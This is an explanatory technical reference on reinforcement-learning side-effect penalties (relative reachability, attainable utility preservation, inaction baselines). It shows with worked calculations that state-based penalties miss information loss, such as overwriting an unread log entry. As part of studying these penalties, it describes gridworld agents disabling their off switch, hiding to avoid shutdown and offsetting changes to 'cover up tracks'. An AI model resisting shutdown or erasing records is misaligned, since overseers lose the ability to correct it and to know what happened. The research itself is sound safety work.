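# How reversibility and impact penalties handle the loss of information

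## Side-effect penalties, hidden facts and what it means to lose information

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, a side effect is a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example of an agent that has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest path. The agent's reward depends only on speed, so it walks into the vase and breaks it. The paper also describes an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a mistake, because the agent could have reached B by a slightly longer route, whereas it could not have made an omelette without breaking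 eggs.

Software agents built on language models now cause similar side effects outside toy environments. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the files and databases that such agents work in, lists deleted files, wrongly installed packages and incorrect database writes among the harms. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark that counts an agent's unauthorised writes even when the agent completes its task.

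A designer could try to forbid each unwanted change by name. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, object that such lists take a great deal of labour, break easily and are unlikely to scale. A blanket constraint does no better, since a rule against ever putting the starting state out of reach would forbid the omelette at any price. The usual remedy is therefore a general penalty, which the designer subtracts from the task reward at every step:

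total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, d measures how far the resulting state deviates from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty for deviation. Suppose that the agent loses 1 point by walking round the vase, that breaking either the vase or the eggs gives d = 0.2, and that β is 20. Each breakage then carries a penalty of 4 points. The agent walks round the vase, because smashing it would save only 1 point, but it still breaks the eggs to make an omelette that earns 50 points. If β were 500, the penalty would be 100 points and the agent wouldn't make the omelette either.

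Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans write in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that most proposals in the literature fit this form. This approach might work because people have already arranged their homes and offices much as they like them, so a large change is more likely to be bad. Lindner and colleagues call this a coarse approximation to what the designer wants, which seems fair.

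The measure d comes in several versions. Relative reachability measures the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each state, and attainable utility preservation measures the change in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, still follows the first idea when it describes side-effect avoidance as penalising an agent for making states unreachable.

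### The three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the state of the world when the agent was switched on. This works where the agent is the only cause of change. Elsewhere it leads to interference, in which the agent prevents changes that people or other processes would cause. In a simulated restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can return to the starting state. Agents trained with this baseline, using either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty, took the dish off the belt, although they could have reached their own goal just as quickly without touching it.

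The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But suppose the agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so every step on which the rescued vase is intact can count as a deviation, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. This is called offsetting, and Lindner and colleagues describe it as an agent that "covers up its tracks".

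The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's last action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and undoing the change later doesn't cancel the penalty. Some harm is delayed. If an agent sets a vase on a moving belt, for example, the vase is still intact one step later. The penalty therefore runs two branches forward with the agent idle, one after the action and one after doing nothing, and compares what happens along these "inaction rollouts". In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting when paired with either of the two measures above.

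It has its own weaknesses. If an agent is driving a car, doing nothing leads to a crash, and almost any action looks harmless compared with a crash. Lindner and colleagues also repeat the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door behind it doesn't cancel that penalty, so the agent has no reason to do so.

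All three baselines are complete states of the world, as is the current state that d compares with them. The formula has no term for what anyone knows about these states.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Krakovna and colleagues place their agent in a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Before each action, the agent receives the true current state, which is a full description of the world at that moment, including whatever would be hidden from a real observer. The agent therefore always knows the current state, even when the results of its actions are uncertain. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes such an agent as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". The world that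 Leike and colleagues built to test side effects is also an MDP, as are all but one of their other test worlds.

Real agents can seldom observe the true state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learning theory, gives the example of a medical system that receives lab results and symptoms but never observes the disease itself. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this by adding to the MDP a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation for each action and resulting state. The agent has only its history, the sequence of actions and observations so far, from which it can work out a belief, a probability for every possible true state.

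Kaelbling and colleagues show how a belief changes using a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. A step east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west. If the end of the corridor blocks a move, the agent stays put. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to each ordinary cell. After it steps east and does not see the goal, the probability of the first cell drops to 0.10, and those of the second and fourth rise to 0.45 each. After another step east without seeing the goal, the probability of the fourth cell is 0.736. Although every cell the agent has seen looks the same, it has learned a good deal about its position from its moves and from not seeing the goal. Once it has computed the belief correctly, it can discard the history, which contains no further information about the current state.

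POMDPs do not separate sensing actions from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that in general every action does both. For example, a robot that drives forward may find out, by crashing, that it was in a dead end. An action taken for ordinary reasons can also leave the agent or someone else less able to find something out.

What an agent can achieve depends on which states it can tell apart. In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) place an agent at random on a three-by-three grid and ask how many steps it needs, on average, to reach the goal in the corner. An agent that can always see where it is needs 2.25 steps. Two sensors in the right cells are enough to match that, because the agent can go right in cells without a sensor and down in cells with one. If the two sensors are in badly chosen cells, the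 best possible average is 2.75, even though the grid, the moves and the goal are the same.

Konsta and colleagues treat a POMDP as an MDP with the restriction that the agent must act the same wherever two histories look the same. A full-state policy lacks that restriction and may use the true state, including facts no real agent could know. The distinction matters for side effects because many penalties depend on what an agent could still do after an action, so the designer must decide which policies count as available to it. In an MDP, full-state policies count, and the choice is easy to overlook because the agent sees the state. Researchers often start from MDPs, probably partly for convenience. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that planning in a general POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it intractable at scale.

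### A hidden fact and its record

To say how much an observer has lost, one needs a unit. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

A fact that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 carries 1 bit of uncertainty. At odds of nine to one the uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, and when the fact is known it is zero. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains after an observer sees some evidence.

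Attainable uncertainty is the lowest expected uncertainty about a hidden fact that an observer could still reach by acting and looking. For an observer with history h and a fixed number of steps left,

U(h) = the minimum, over observation-based policies, of the expected value of H(F | h′)

where F is the fact and h′ is the history the observer will have at the end. An action causes information loss if it raises this number for some named observer and some named fact. The term is not a standard one, but the quantity is close to something engineers already compute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty*, look for the rule for querying sensors that leaves the least conditional entropy about how a system started. In their smallest example the system starts in state 0 or state 1 with equal chance and then emits a matching signal, so one observation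 removes the whole bit and a second removes nothing. They use this to prove that no reward attached to beliefs alone can add up to their objective, because the first arrival at certainty would have to earn 1 and the next step, with the very same belief, 0. (A reward for the change from one belief to the next escapes that argument.)

Their observer can only choose where to look. *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (Shi, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) lets actions affect the world as well as what the agent observes. Its planner minimises the remaining entropy about a past event, such as whether an intruder came through, minus a weight times the probability of completing the task. In both papers, the aim is for the agent to learn the fact. Attainable uncertainty requires only that the observer could still learn it.

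The simplest case has one fact, F, and one record of it, M. F is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and no action can change it. For example, F could represent whether a parcel arrived yesterday. M is a log entry that starts out equal to F, and the agent has not looked at it. At each step, the agent can do nothing, look at M, write 0 or 1 into M, or report a guess about F.

At the start, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about F, but its attainable uncertainty is 0 because looking at M would reveal F. After the agent writes 0 to M, M reads 0 whether F is 0 or 1, so neither looking at it nor any other action reveals anything about F. Attainable uncertainty has risen from 0 to 1 bit. Before writing, the agent could have looked at M and guessed F correctly every time, but now its best guess is right only half the time.

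Yet the write does no permanent damage to M, because the agent can still set it to 1 or 0 as often as it likes. A full-state policy would restore the original state exactly by writing the value of F, but the agent cannot follow that policy because it does not know which value to write. The true state may not even have changed. In the half of cases where F is 0, M was 0 before the write and is 0 after it. The bit of information is still lost, because the agent can no longer tell those cases from the ones where F is 1.

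The loss also depends on whose knowledge is measured. If the agent looks before writing 0, it remembers the answer and loses nothing, while a colleague who never looked and cannot ask loses the full bit. A colleague who does not suspect the write is worse off, because she reads 0, concludes that F is 0, and is wrong half the time without doubting it. The entropy of her own belief is zero, so the loss has to be calculated from a model in which the agent may have written to M. Unintended changes to what a person or a machine knows or believes are called epistemic side effects.

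Leike and colleagues had suggested a similar idea in 2017. They mentioned, as one possible definition of a side effect, the amount of information lost relative to an earlier state that people consider desirable, but they left the formal work to others.

### Overwriting, misplacing and switching off

One way to lose information, as in the record example, is to overwrite or destroy whatever carried it. The fact is still true after the evidence for it is gone. Whether anyone can undo the damage depends on what else carries the same information. *Planarian* argues that running agents safely requires the ability to roll the environment back after a mistake. Rollback works on an overwritten file because the system kept what it needs to restore the old version, so nobody has to remember its contents. The example with F and M has no copy to restore from.

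Moving things to unknown places is different, because the hidden fact is a location and the agent's own action hid it. Suppose a cleaning robot sweeps a set of keys off the table into one of ten drawers, each equally likely, and keeps no record of which. The owner, who knew where the keys were, now faces log₂ 10 bits of uncertainty, or about 3.3. If she has an afternoon to open every drawer, she can reduce that to zero, so her attainable uncertainty over that period has not risen, although the search takes up her time. If she can open only one drawer before she must leave, the expected remaining uncertainty is nine tenths of log₂ 9, or about 2.9 bits. Attainable uncertainty depends on the time allowed, which is why the definition fixes a number of steps.

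An agent that disables a sensor may leave the fact, the record and every object in place and change only the observations, as in the grid where moving two sensors raised the best average from 2.25 steps to 2.75. Someone may be able to switch the sensor back on, which fully repairs the loss if the facts are lasting ones. For example, a camera shows the same room once its cap is off again. Switching the sensor back on does not recover information about events that passed while it was off. If a patrol robot turns off a corridor camera for an hour, and nothing else recorded who went by, turning the camera on again does not help anyone find out whether an intruder came through during that hour.

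Side effects that the agent merely fails to notice are a separate problem. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, classify negative side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and observability. Observability is whether the agent can observe the effect, or the conditions that trigger it, fully, partly or not at all. It depends on the agent's sensors and on how the agent represents the world. The researchers also note that an agent can observe an effect without recognising it as a negative side effect. For example, a robot may detect the scratch it left on a wall without knowing that the owner minds.

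A scratch the agent doesn't notice doesn't necessarily destroy any information, since the owner can still see it. In the record example, the agent knows that it wrote 0, but the bit it overwrote is lost. Better sensors, or a richer model of what people dislike, would help with the scratch, but they would help with the record only if they led the agent to look at M before writing or to leave it alone.

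The two problems meet when reversing a side effect requires knowing the earlier state. Saisubramanian and colleagues count a side effect as reversible if the agent or someone else can reverse or negate it. Their example is marks on a wall, which someone can repaint, but that person has to know what colour the wall was. They also list partially observable settings as an open question, because an agent that has only a belief about the state can't link feedback to an exact state. The same belief may therefore receive conflicting feedback, and how cautious the agent becomes depends on how its designers combine it.

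## Relative reachability and the overwritten record

When someone repaints a marked wall, the relative reachability penalty depends only on whether some course of action leads back to the old colour, not on whether the person repainting it knows what that colour was. Researchers still start from relative reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, presents it as a way of encouraging reversibility, but builds its own method on attainable utility preservation, a closely related approach.

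### How the penalty works

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N]

where π is a policy, N is the number of steps π takes to get from x to y, and E is the expected value. The reachability discount γᵣ is at most 1. If it is 0.99, a state one step away has reachability 0.99, a state ten steps away has about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has 0. If γᵣ is 1, the number of steps stops mattering, and R is simply the highest probability with which any policy ever reaches y.

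The simplest penalty built on R is unreachability, which measures how hard it is to get from the current state s back to the baseline state s′:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Any irreversible change sends this to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs the agent no more than breaking one. Relative reachability avoids the problem by averaging over every state y in the set of states S:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

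A state adds to the sum only if it is harder to reach from the current state than from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases and four states. When the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the state with both vases intact or the state in which only the other vase is broken. These are two of the four states, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. If the agent then breaks the other vase, the stepwise baseline gives a further penalty of 1/4.

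To catch delayed effects, the researchers replace R in this formula with an average over the inaction rollout:

RV(s; y) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · R(sₖ; y)

Here sₖ is the state k idle steps after s, and γ is the task's discount factor. The weights add up to 1, so a loss that begins at once and lasts forever counts in full. A loss that begins after k steps and lasts forever counts for γᵏ of the full amount. For example, if γ is 0.9 and a vase will fall off a belt and break in two steps, the agent receives 81% of the full penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

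### Tests in worlds without hidden facts

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties on a tabular Q-learning agent, which keeps a separate value estimate for each combination of state and action. The agent explored at random less and less over 9,000 episodes, then not at all for a further 1,000. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. They used a perfect model of the environment to determine the outcomes of doing nothing.

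In the sushi restaurant, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, agents with any of the three penalties scored close to 1. With the starting state as baseline, agents with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties interfered and scored 0. The agent with the unreachability penalty avoided interference even with that baseline, but only because it can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at 1 and gives it no reason to touch the dish. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld.

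The two inaction baselines gave different results in the test with a vase on a conveyor belt. With the baseline that runs from the start of the episode, discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, every penalty did well.

In a third world, designed by Leike and colleagues, a box blocks the agent's path. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the starting state exactly. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent penalized for it chose the corner with every baseline. With relative reachability, the agent came close to the best possible score, because pushing the box into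 the corner makes many more states unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues also tested a world in which the agent can disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the version of relative reachability that counts only losses failed to penalize the agent for disabling the switch, because doing so left it with more options. Penalizing gains as well as losses prevented this but also discouraged useful changes.

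In the sushi, vase and box worlds, the agent can see everything, and none of the objects is a record of anything else. The agent built its table of reachabilities by noting which state followed which, which was possible only because it could tell all the states apart. These worlds are good tests of interference, offsetting and sensitivity to the size of an effect, at least at a very small scale, but they provide no evidence on whether the penalty protects information.

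The follow-up work has the same limit, because its agent also receives the state at every step. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people will later want to do other things in the same place. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to reach possible future goals, excluding those that would have become unreachable anyway. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The exact version avoided both side effects and interference in every gridworld small enough to compute it. A neural network approximation still caused about 0.5 side effects per episode in a two-box puzzle and about 1 per episode in a three-box puzzle.

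### What the agent pays for losing a record

The record example, in which a log entry M starts out equal to a hidden fact F, can fill this gap. The calculations below are original to this reference.

There are four states, one for each combination of F and M. Suppose the agent writes 0 into M without looking at it. If F is 0, then M was already 0, so the current state matches the baseline and the penalty is 0. If F is 1, M is 1 in the baseline and 0 in the current state. The agent can move between these two states with a single write, and it can't reach the states with F = 0 from either of them. Nothing has become unreachable, so without discounting the penalty is again 0.

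With a reachability discount of 0.99, only one term of the penalty is nonzero. The state in which F and M are both 1 is now one step away, so its reachability has dropped from 1 to 0.99. Averaged over four states, this drop gives a penalty of 0.0025. The penalty applies only when F is 1, so it averages 0.00125. Rollouts make no difference, because nothing in this world changes while the agent is idle.

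A large enough weight β could make up for such a small number. But when F is 1, β would have to be 400 for the overwrite to incur a penalty of even one point, which is more than the largest value Krakovna and colleagues tried.

The 0.0025 penalty is for the one step it takes to set the entry back, not for the lost bit. Suppose the agent instead flips the entry, and everyone who later reads the log knows this. They can still work out F, so no information is lost. Yet the penalty is 0.0025 whatever F is, twice the average penalty for the overwrite that destroyed the bit.

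Now suppose the agent can burn the record permanently. M can be 0, 1 or burnt, which makes six states. Before burning the record, the agent can reach the three states with the true value of F. Afterwards, it can reach only the one in which the record is burnt. Losing two of the six states gives an undiscounted penalty of 1/3 (0.332 with the discount). At β = 300, the penalty for burning the record is about 100 points, compared with at most 0.75 points for overwriting it.

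So relative reachability does penalize burning the record, but it would penalize burning a shopping list in the same way. If M had been a random digit with no connection to F, burning it would still remove two states out of six. The penalty measures the loss of an object's possible states, regardless of what those states meant.

This is clearer with two identical records. There are then 18 states, and the agent can at first reach nine of them. Burning one copy leaves three reachable states, for a penalty of 6/18, or 1/3, although the other copy still shows the value of F. Burning the remaining copy leaves one, for a penalty of 2/18, or 1/9. The first penalty is three times as large as the second, even though only the second burning loses the bit.

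| Action | Information lost about F | Undiscounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the only record | 1 bit | 0 |
| Flip the only record, with readers aware of it | none | 0 |
| Burn the only record | 1 bit | 1/3 |
| Burn a note unrelated to F | none | 1/3 |
| Burn one of two copies | none | 1/3 |
| Burn the remaining copy | 1 bit | 1/9 |

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most. This would help with many ordinary side effects, but not with the overwritten record, because every term in the sum is zero without discounting, whatever its weight.

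In 2017, Leike and colleagues suggested that a side effect might be defined by how much information is lost or by how hard it is to return to the earlier state. Unreachability roughly measures the second. The two definitions give very different answers in the record example, where returning takes at most one write but a full bit of information is lost. The information definition is also incomplete, because a fully specified state contains no uncertainty. Information can only be lost relative to some observer and some fact, and Leike and colleagues name neither.

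### Records and memories as part of the state

The best defence of relative reachability is that these examples describe the world in too little detail. A complete state includes every record and every human memory. If the agent destroys the evidence that a parcel arrived, states in which somebody has that evidence should become harder to reach, and the measure should penalise the agent for that.

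This is correct for the burnt note. The intact note is part of the state and no policy can bring it back, so the agent receives a penalty. An agent that permanently damages someone's memory also receives one.

The defence fails for the overwritten entry. Suppose that the state includes the memory of a colleague who never saw the log. The states in which she knows the truth about the parcel are still easy to reach, because R takes the maximum over full-state policies. Under one such policy, the agent writes the true value of F back into the log. Under another, it tells her whether the parcel arrived. Both policies depend on F, which no one can find out any more, but the maximum still includes them. Adding to the state doesn't fix this, because the policies can still depend on information that no one has, and a richer state only gives them more ways to repair the loss.

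The undiscounted penalty wouldn't steer the agent away from the lines that matter even if every real write had some irreversible effect, such as a new timestamp or wear on the disk. The penalty would then be above zero, but it would be the same for writing on a blank line.

The formula builds in this knowledge by fixing x and y before it picks the best policy. Each policy looks harmless on its own, but only someone who knows F can choose between them. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, states the general rule that an agent can base its choice of action only on what it observes and remembers, even though the action's effects can depend on anything in the current state.

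*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a full-state policy is a harmless idealisation that cleverer agents will approach. The paper separates out the part of an agent's regret, compared with the full-state optimum, that comes from incomplete information, and notes that learning a more accurate representation can't remove it. With two possible choices, this part is above zero exactly when each choice still has some chance of being the better one, which is the case for anyone who has to guess F after the overwrite.

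Relative reachability treats misplaced objects similarly. Suppose a robot sweeps keys into one of ten drawers, and that opening a drawer takes one step and carrying the keys back to the table takes another. A full-state policy goes straight to the right drawer, so the reachability of "keys on the table" drops only from 1 to 0.98. For an owner who has to open the drawers one after another, it drops to about 0.94, so the penalty counts only about a third of the delay she faces. If the robot caps a camera instead, the full-state policy doesn't need the camera, and the agent is penalized only for the step of taking the cap off again.

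### Undoing an action without knowing what it undid

A distinction from automated planning fits the overwritten record well. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it in every state under consideration. Writing 0 is reversible in each state taken separately but not uniformly reversible, because a sequence that leaves M at 0 is wrong when F is 1, and one that leaves M at 1 is wrong when F is 0.

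Uniform reversibility is probably too strict to serve as a measure of information loss. A fixed sequence can't react to anything, so an action fails the test even if undoing it only requires checking a backup. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) therefore allows undo plans that include observations and branch on the results. In the paper's example, a satellite instrument loses its calibration when it is switched off and on again. How to recalibrate it depends on where the satellite is pointing, and the plan can include a step to observe this.

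Daum and colleagues treat whatever the action itself overwrites differently, setting up a separate planning problem for each possible old value and making that value part of the goal. In the record example, one problem's goal is to return M to 0 and the other's is to return it to 1. Both are trivial to solve, so the write counts as undoable, even though nobody who reads the log afterwards can tell which of the two problems they face.

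Daum and colleagues apply their check to cloud management, where restarting a server may overwrite properties that an administrator can't restore with the available commands. The check flags a property that no command can set, but it passes one that a command can set to any value, even if no one recorded the old value.

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, extend this line of work to software agents. They calculate the budget needed to undo an action and propose that an agent may act alone when a small budget is certain to be enough, and should otherwise ask a human. In their shopping example, undoing the addition of an item to the cart needs a budget of 1. Undoing an order needs at least 12, since the agent may have to return the item, search again and put it back in the cart.

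By this standard, overwriting the log entry also has a budget of 1, the same as the item in the cart. Their uniform version doesn't change the result as long as the log starts out correct. It requires a single policy for all starting states, but that policy may respond to the full current state, so it can write 1 when F is 1 and do nothing when F is 0. Canonaco and colleagues state that they assume full observability, so this isn't an error in their mathematics, but it would be a problem for anyone who used the budget to decide which files an agent may change without asking.

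Admitting only policies that a real agent could follow would not by itself repair relative reachability. The goal in R is a single complete state, such as the one in which F and M are both 1. After the overwrite, an agent that has not looked at F can set M to 1 and reach that state whenever F is 1, which is half the time. It could have done no better before the overwrite, because it has no control over F. The same holds for the other three states, so the restricted penalty without discounting would still be zero.

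The loss affects the penalty only if the goal links the record to the fact, as in "make the entry correct and leave it so". In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues use single goal states because more complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For instance, an agent that preserves each of two vases can also do a task that needs both. Making the entry correct doesn't break down this way, because the agent needs the lost information to know which of the two simple goals to pursue. Attainable utility preservation can express the linked goal as a reward for a correct report, but it also misses the overwrite if its designer computes it over true states.

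### The stepwise baseline and evidence that fades

Computing the stepwise inaction baseline requires knowing the previous state. An agent that writes 0 without first reading the record doesn't know whether its penalty is 0.0025 or 0. In the experiments, a simulator had access to that state. If a simulator computed the penalty here and included it in the agent's reward, the agent could infer F from the amount. The agent could then recover the overwritten fact during training, but not when deployed without a simulator.

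Krakovna described a related difficulty on AXRP. Suppose a human comes in to eat the sushi one time in ten. Whether the agent may let the dish go to waste depends on whether the human was going to come this time, so averaging over the possibilities gives the wrong comparison. In a simulator, one can fix the random seed and rerun the same episode without the agent's actions. She found this unsatisfying for the real world, where no one can fix the seed.

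The stepwise baseline also includes past losses. One step after the overwrite, the entry is 0 in the baseline too, so the agent has no further reason to correct it. An agent that saw a 1 in the log and then wrote 0 still remembers the right value and could restore it. But writing 1 would now be a departure from the baseline, and with the discount of 0.99 it would add another penalty of 0.0025, exactly as much as the original overwrite did.

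The open door example raised the same problem, and Krakovna and colleagues concluded from it in 2020 that designers should return to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode. Krakovna said on AXRP that she no longer considered the stepwise baseline a good idea, but that she didn't have a good answer for what should replace it. The older baseline helps when the agent remembers the 1, because the penalty lasts until the agent restores the entry. It doesn't help when the agent never looked, because the agent is wrong half the time whether it leaves the entry at 0 or changes it to 1, and its average penalty is 0.00125 either way.

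*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of these methods, points out that a rollout has to be long enough to include an action's delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues' rollouts have no fixed end, but later steps have less weight. If γ is 0.9, an agent that schedules the deletion of a log for 50 steps from now receives about half a percent of the penalty for deleting it at once, even though the delay doesn't help someone who needs the log in the following year.

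Evidence often disappears without the agent's help. A security system may record over its footage every few days, and rain washes away footprints. Suppose the agent wipes a tape that the recorder would have wiped k steps later. The states that depend on the tape are reachable for k steps in the idle branch and never reachable in the other. The branches differ only during those k steps, whose weights add up to 1 − γᵏ, so the agent receives that fraction of the full penalty. With k = 5, the fraction is 0.41 for γ = 0.9 and 0.05 for γ = 0.99. Krakovna and colleagues report that the original attainable utility method compares the branches only at a single later step. Under such a comparison, the agent would receive no penalty if the recorder would have wiped the tape by that step.

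For a vase, a reduction of this kind seems reasonable. If the vase would have broken in five steps anyway, the agent took away roughly five steps of use. A tape is different, because what someone learns from it outlasts it. Had a guard watched the footage on the third step, he would have known from then on who had been in the corridor.

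## Attainable utility preservation over states and over histories

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in what an agent could achieve, so it might penalize the loss of what the guard could have learned from the tape. Whether it does depends on how the designer works out what the agent could achieve. Alexander Turner, who proposed the method, has published two versions. The first, from 2018, uses what the agent observes, and the second, which later papers build on, uses the true state.

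### How the penalty works

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, work in an MDP that includes an action ∅, which does nothing. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not resemble the task or anything people want. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent would expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that auxiliary reward as well as it could. The penalty adds up the changes:

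PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

This is the stepwise inaction baseline. The units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, so the method divides the penalty by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An action that leaves the agent unable to earn any auxiliary reward has a penalty equal to SCALE, which subtracts exactly λ from the reward. In the paper's test worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, so an agent with λ above 1 never goes to the goal.

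AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, for the same reason that loss-only relative reachability failed in the off-switch world. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent that people are about to switch off could raise its auxiliary values by hiding in the factory, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize it for hiding.

### Five gridworlds

The researchers tested the penalty in five small worlds. Options and Offset are versions of the box and conveyor belt worlds that Krakovna and colleagues used. In Damage, a person paces back and forth across the agent's path. In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables its off switch. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent might block it.

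Each auxiliary reward function assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, and the experiments used 30 of these functions by default. One agent learned by trial and error, without a model of its surroundings. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its learned values for another 2,000. It got the best outcome in every world except Correction, and as few as five random reward functions were enough. Turner and colleagues conclude that the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, so preserving a few arbitrary ones also preserves the one people care about.

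The agent fails on Correction because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is switched on, with a discount γ of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can collect 250 points. If it first does nothing for one step, the penalty is calculated as if it then pursues the auxiliary reward as well as it can, which means disabling the switch on the second step and collecting 249. The penalty is 1, but it should have been close to 250 because the true alternative was shutdown. A second version of the agent, which had a perfect model and compared what would happen if it stayed idle until the ninth step, passed all five tests.

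The agent can observe everything in these worlds except a clock. Like the tests of relative reachability, these worlds provide no evidence on whether the penalty protects information.

### The record under two kinds of value

None of the AUP papers works through a case like the log entry M and the hidden fact F, so the figures here are new calculations. Suppose there is no discounting and only one auxiliary reward, which gives 1 point for reporting F correctly.

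In the state-based version, F is part of the state, so the best policy reports it, just as a full-state policy restored the entry under relative reachability. The attainable value is 1 both before and after the agent writes 0 into M, so the penalty is 0.

Other auxiliary rewards would hardly change this. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that if an agent can always get from either of two states to the other within k steps, then the attainable value of any reward function between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). They present this as a merit of the method, because the penalty is small for changes the agent can easily reverse. A single write takes the agent between the two states of the log, so k is 1 and the difference is at most 1 point, on a scale that reaches 250 when γ is 0.996.

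If the agent must rely on its observations instead, it can only guess after the write, so the attainable value drops from 1 to 1/2. The penalty is 1/2 and SCALE is 1. At the gridworld setting of λ = 0.67, the write therefore lowers the agent's reward by about 0.34 points, or a third of the reward for reaching the goal.

| Action | Penalty from the true state | Penalty from the agent's observations | Penalty from an uninformed colleague's observations |
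|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the only record unread | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Read the only record, then overwrite it | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Flip the only record, with readers aware of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burn the only record unread | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Burn a note unrelated to F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burn one of two copies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is above zero exactly when the colleague loses the bit. No weighting of states gave this result with relative reachability, but here someone had to choose a reward about F. A larger auxiliary set also reduces the penalty. If 29 other rewards each have an attainable value of 1 and the write doesn't change those values, the penalty for the overwrite drops from 0.34 to 0.011 points.

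Random auxiliary rewards would also work to some extent. Suppose that each function gives random values between 0 and 1 to the four states of the record world, and that the agent doesn't see these rewards as it collects them. An agent that can find out F sets M to whichever value gives the higher reward in that case, and gets 2/3 per step on average. An agent that can't find out F has to pick one setting of M for both cases, and gets about 0.617. So the overwrite removes about 7.5% of the reward the agent could attain. With full-state policies and γ at 0.996, the attainable reward for the same random functions changes by only about 0.1% on average. The missing penalty is therefore due to the state-based values, not the random rewards.

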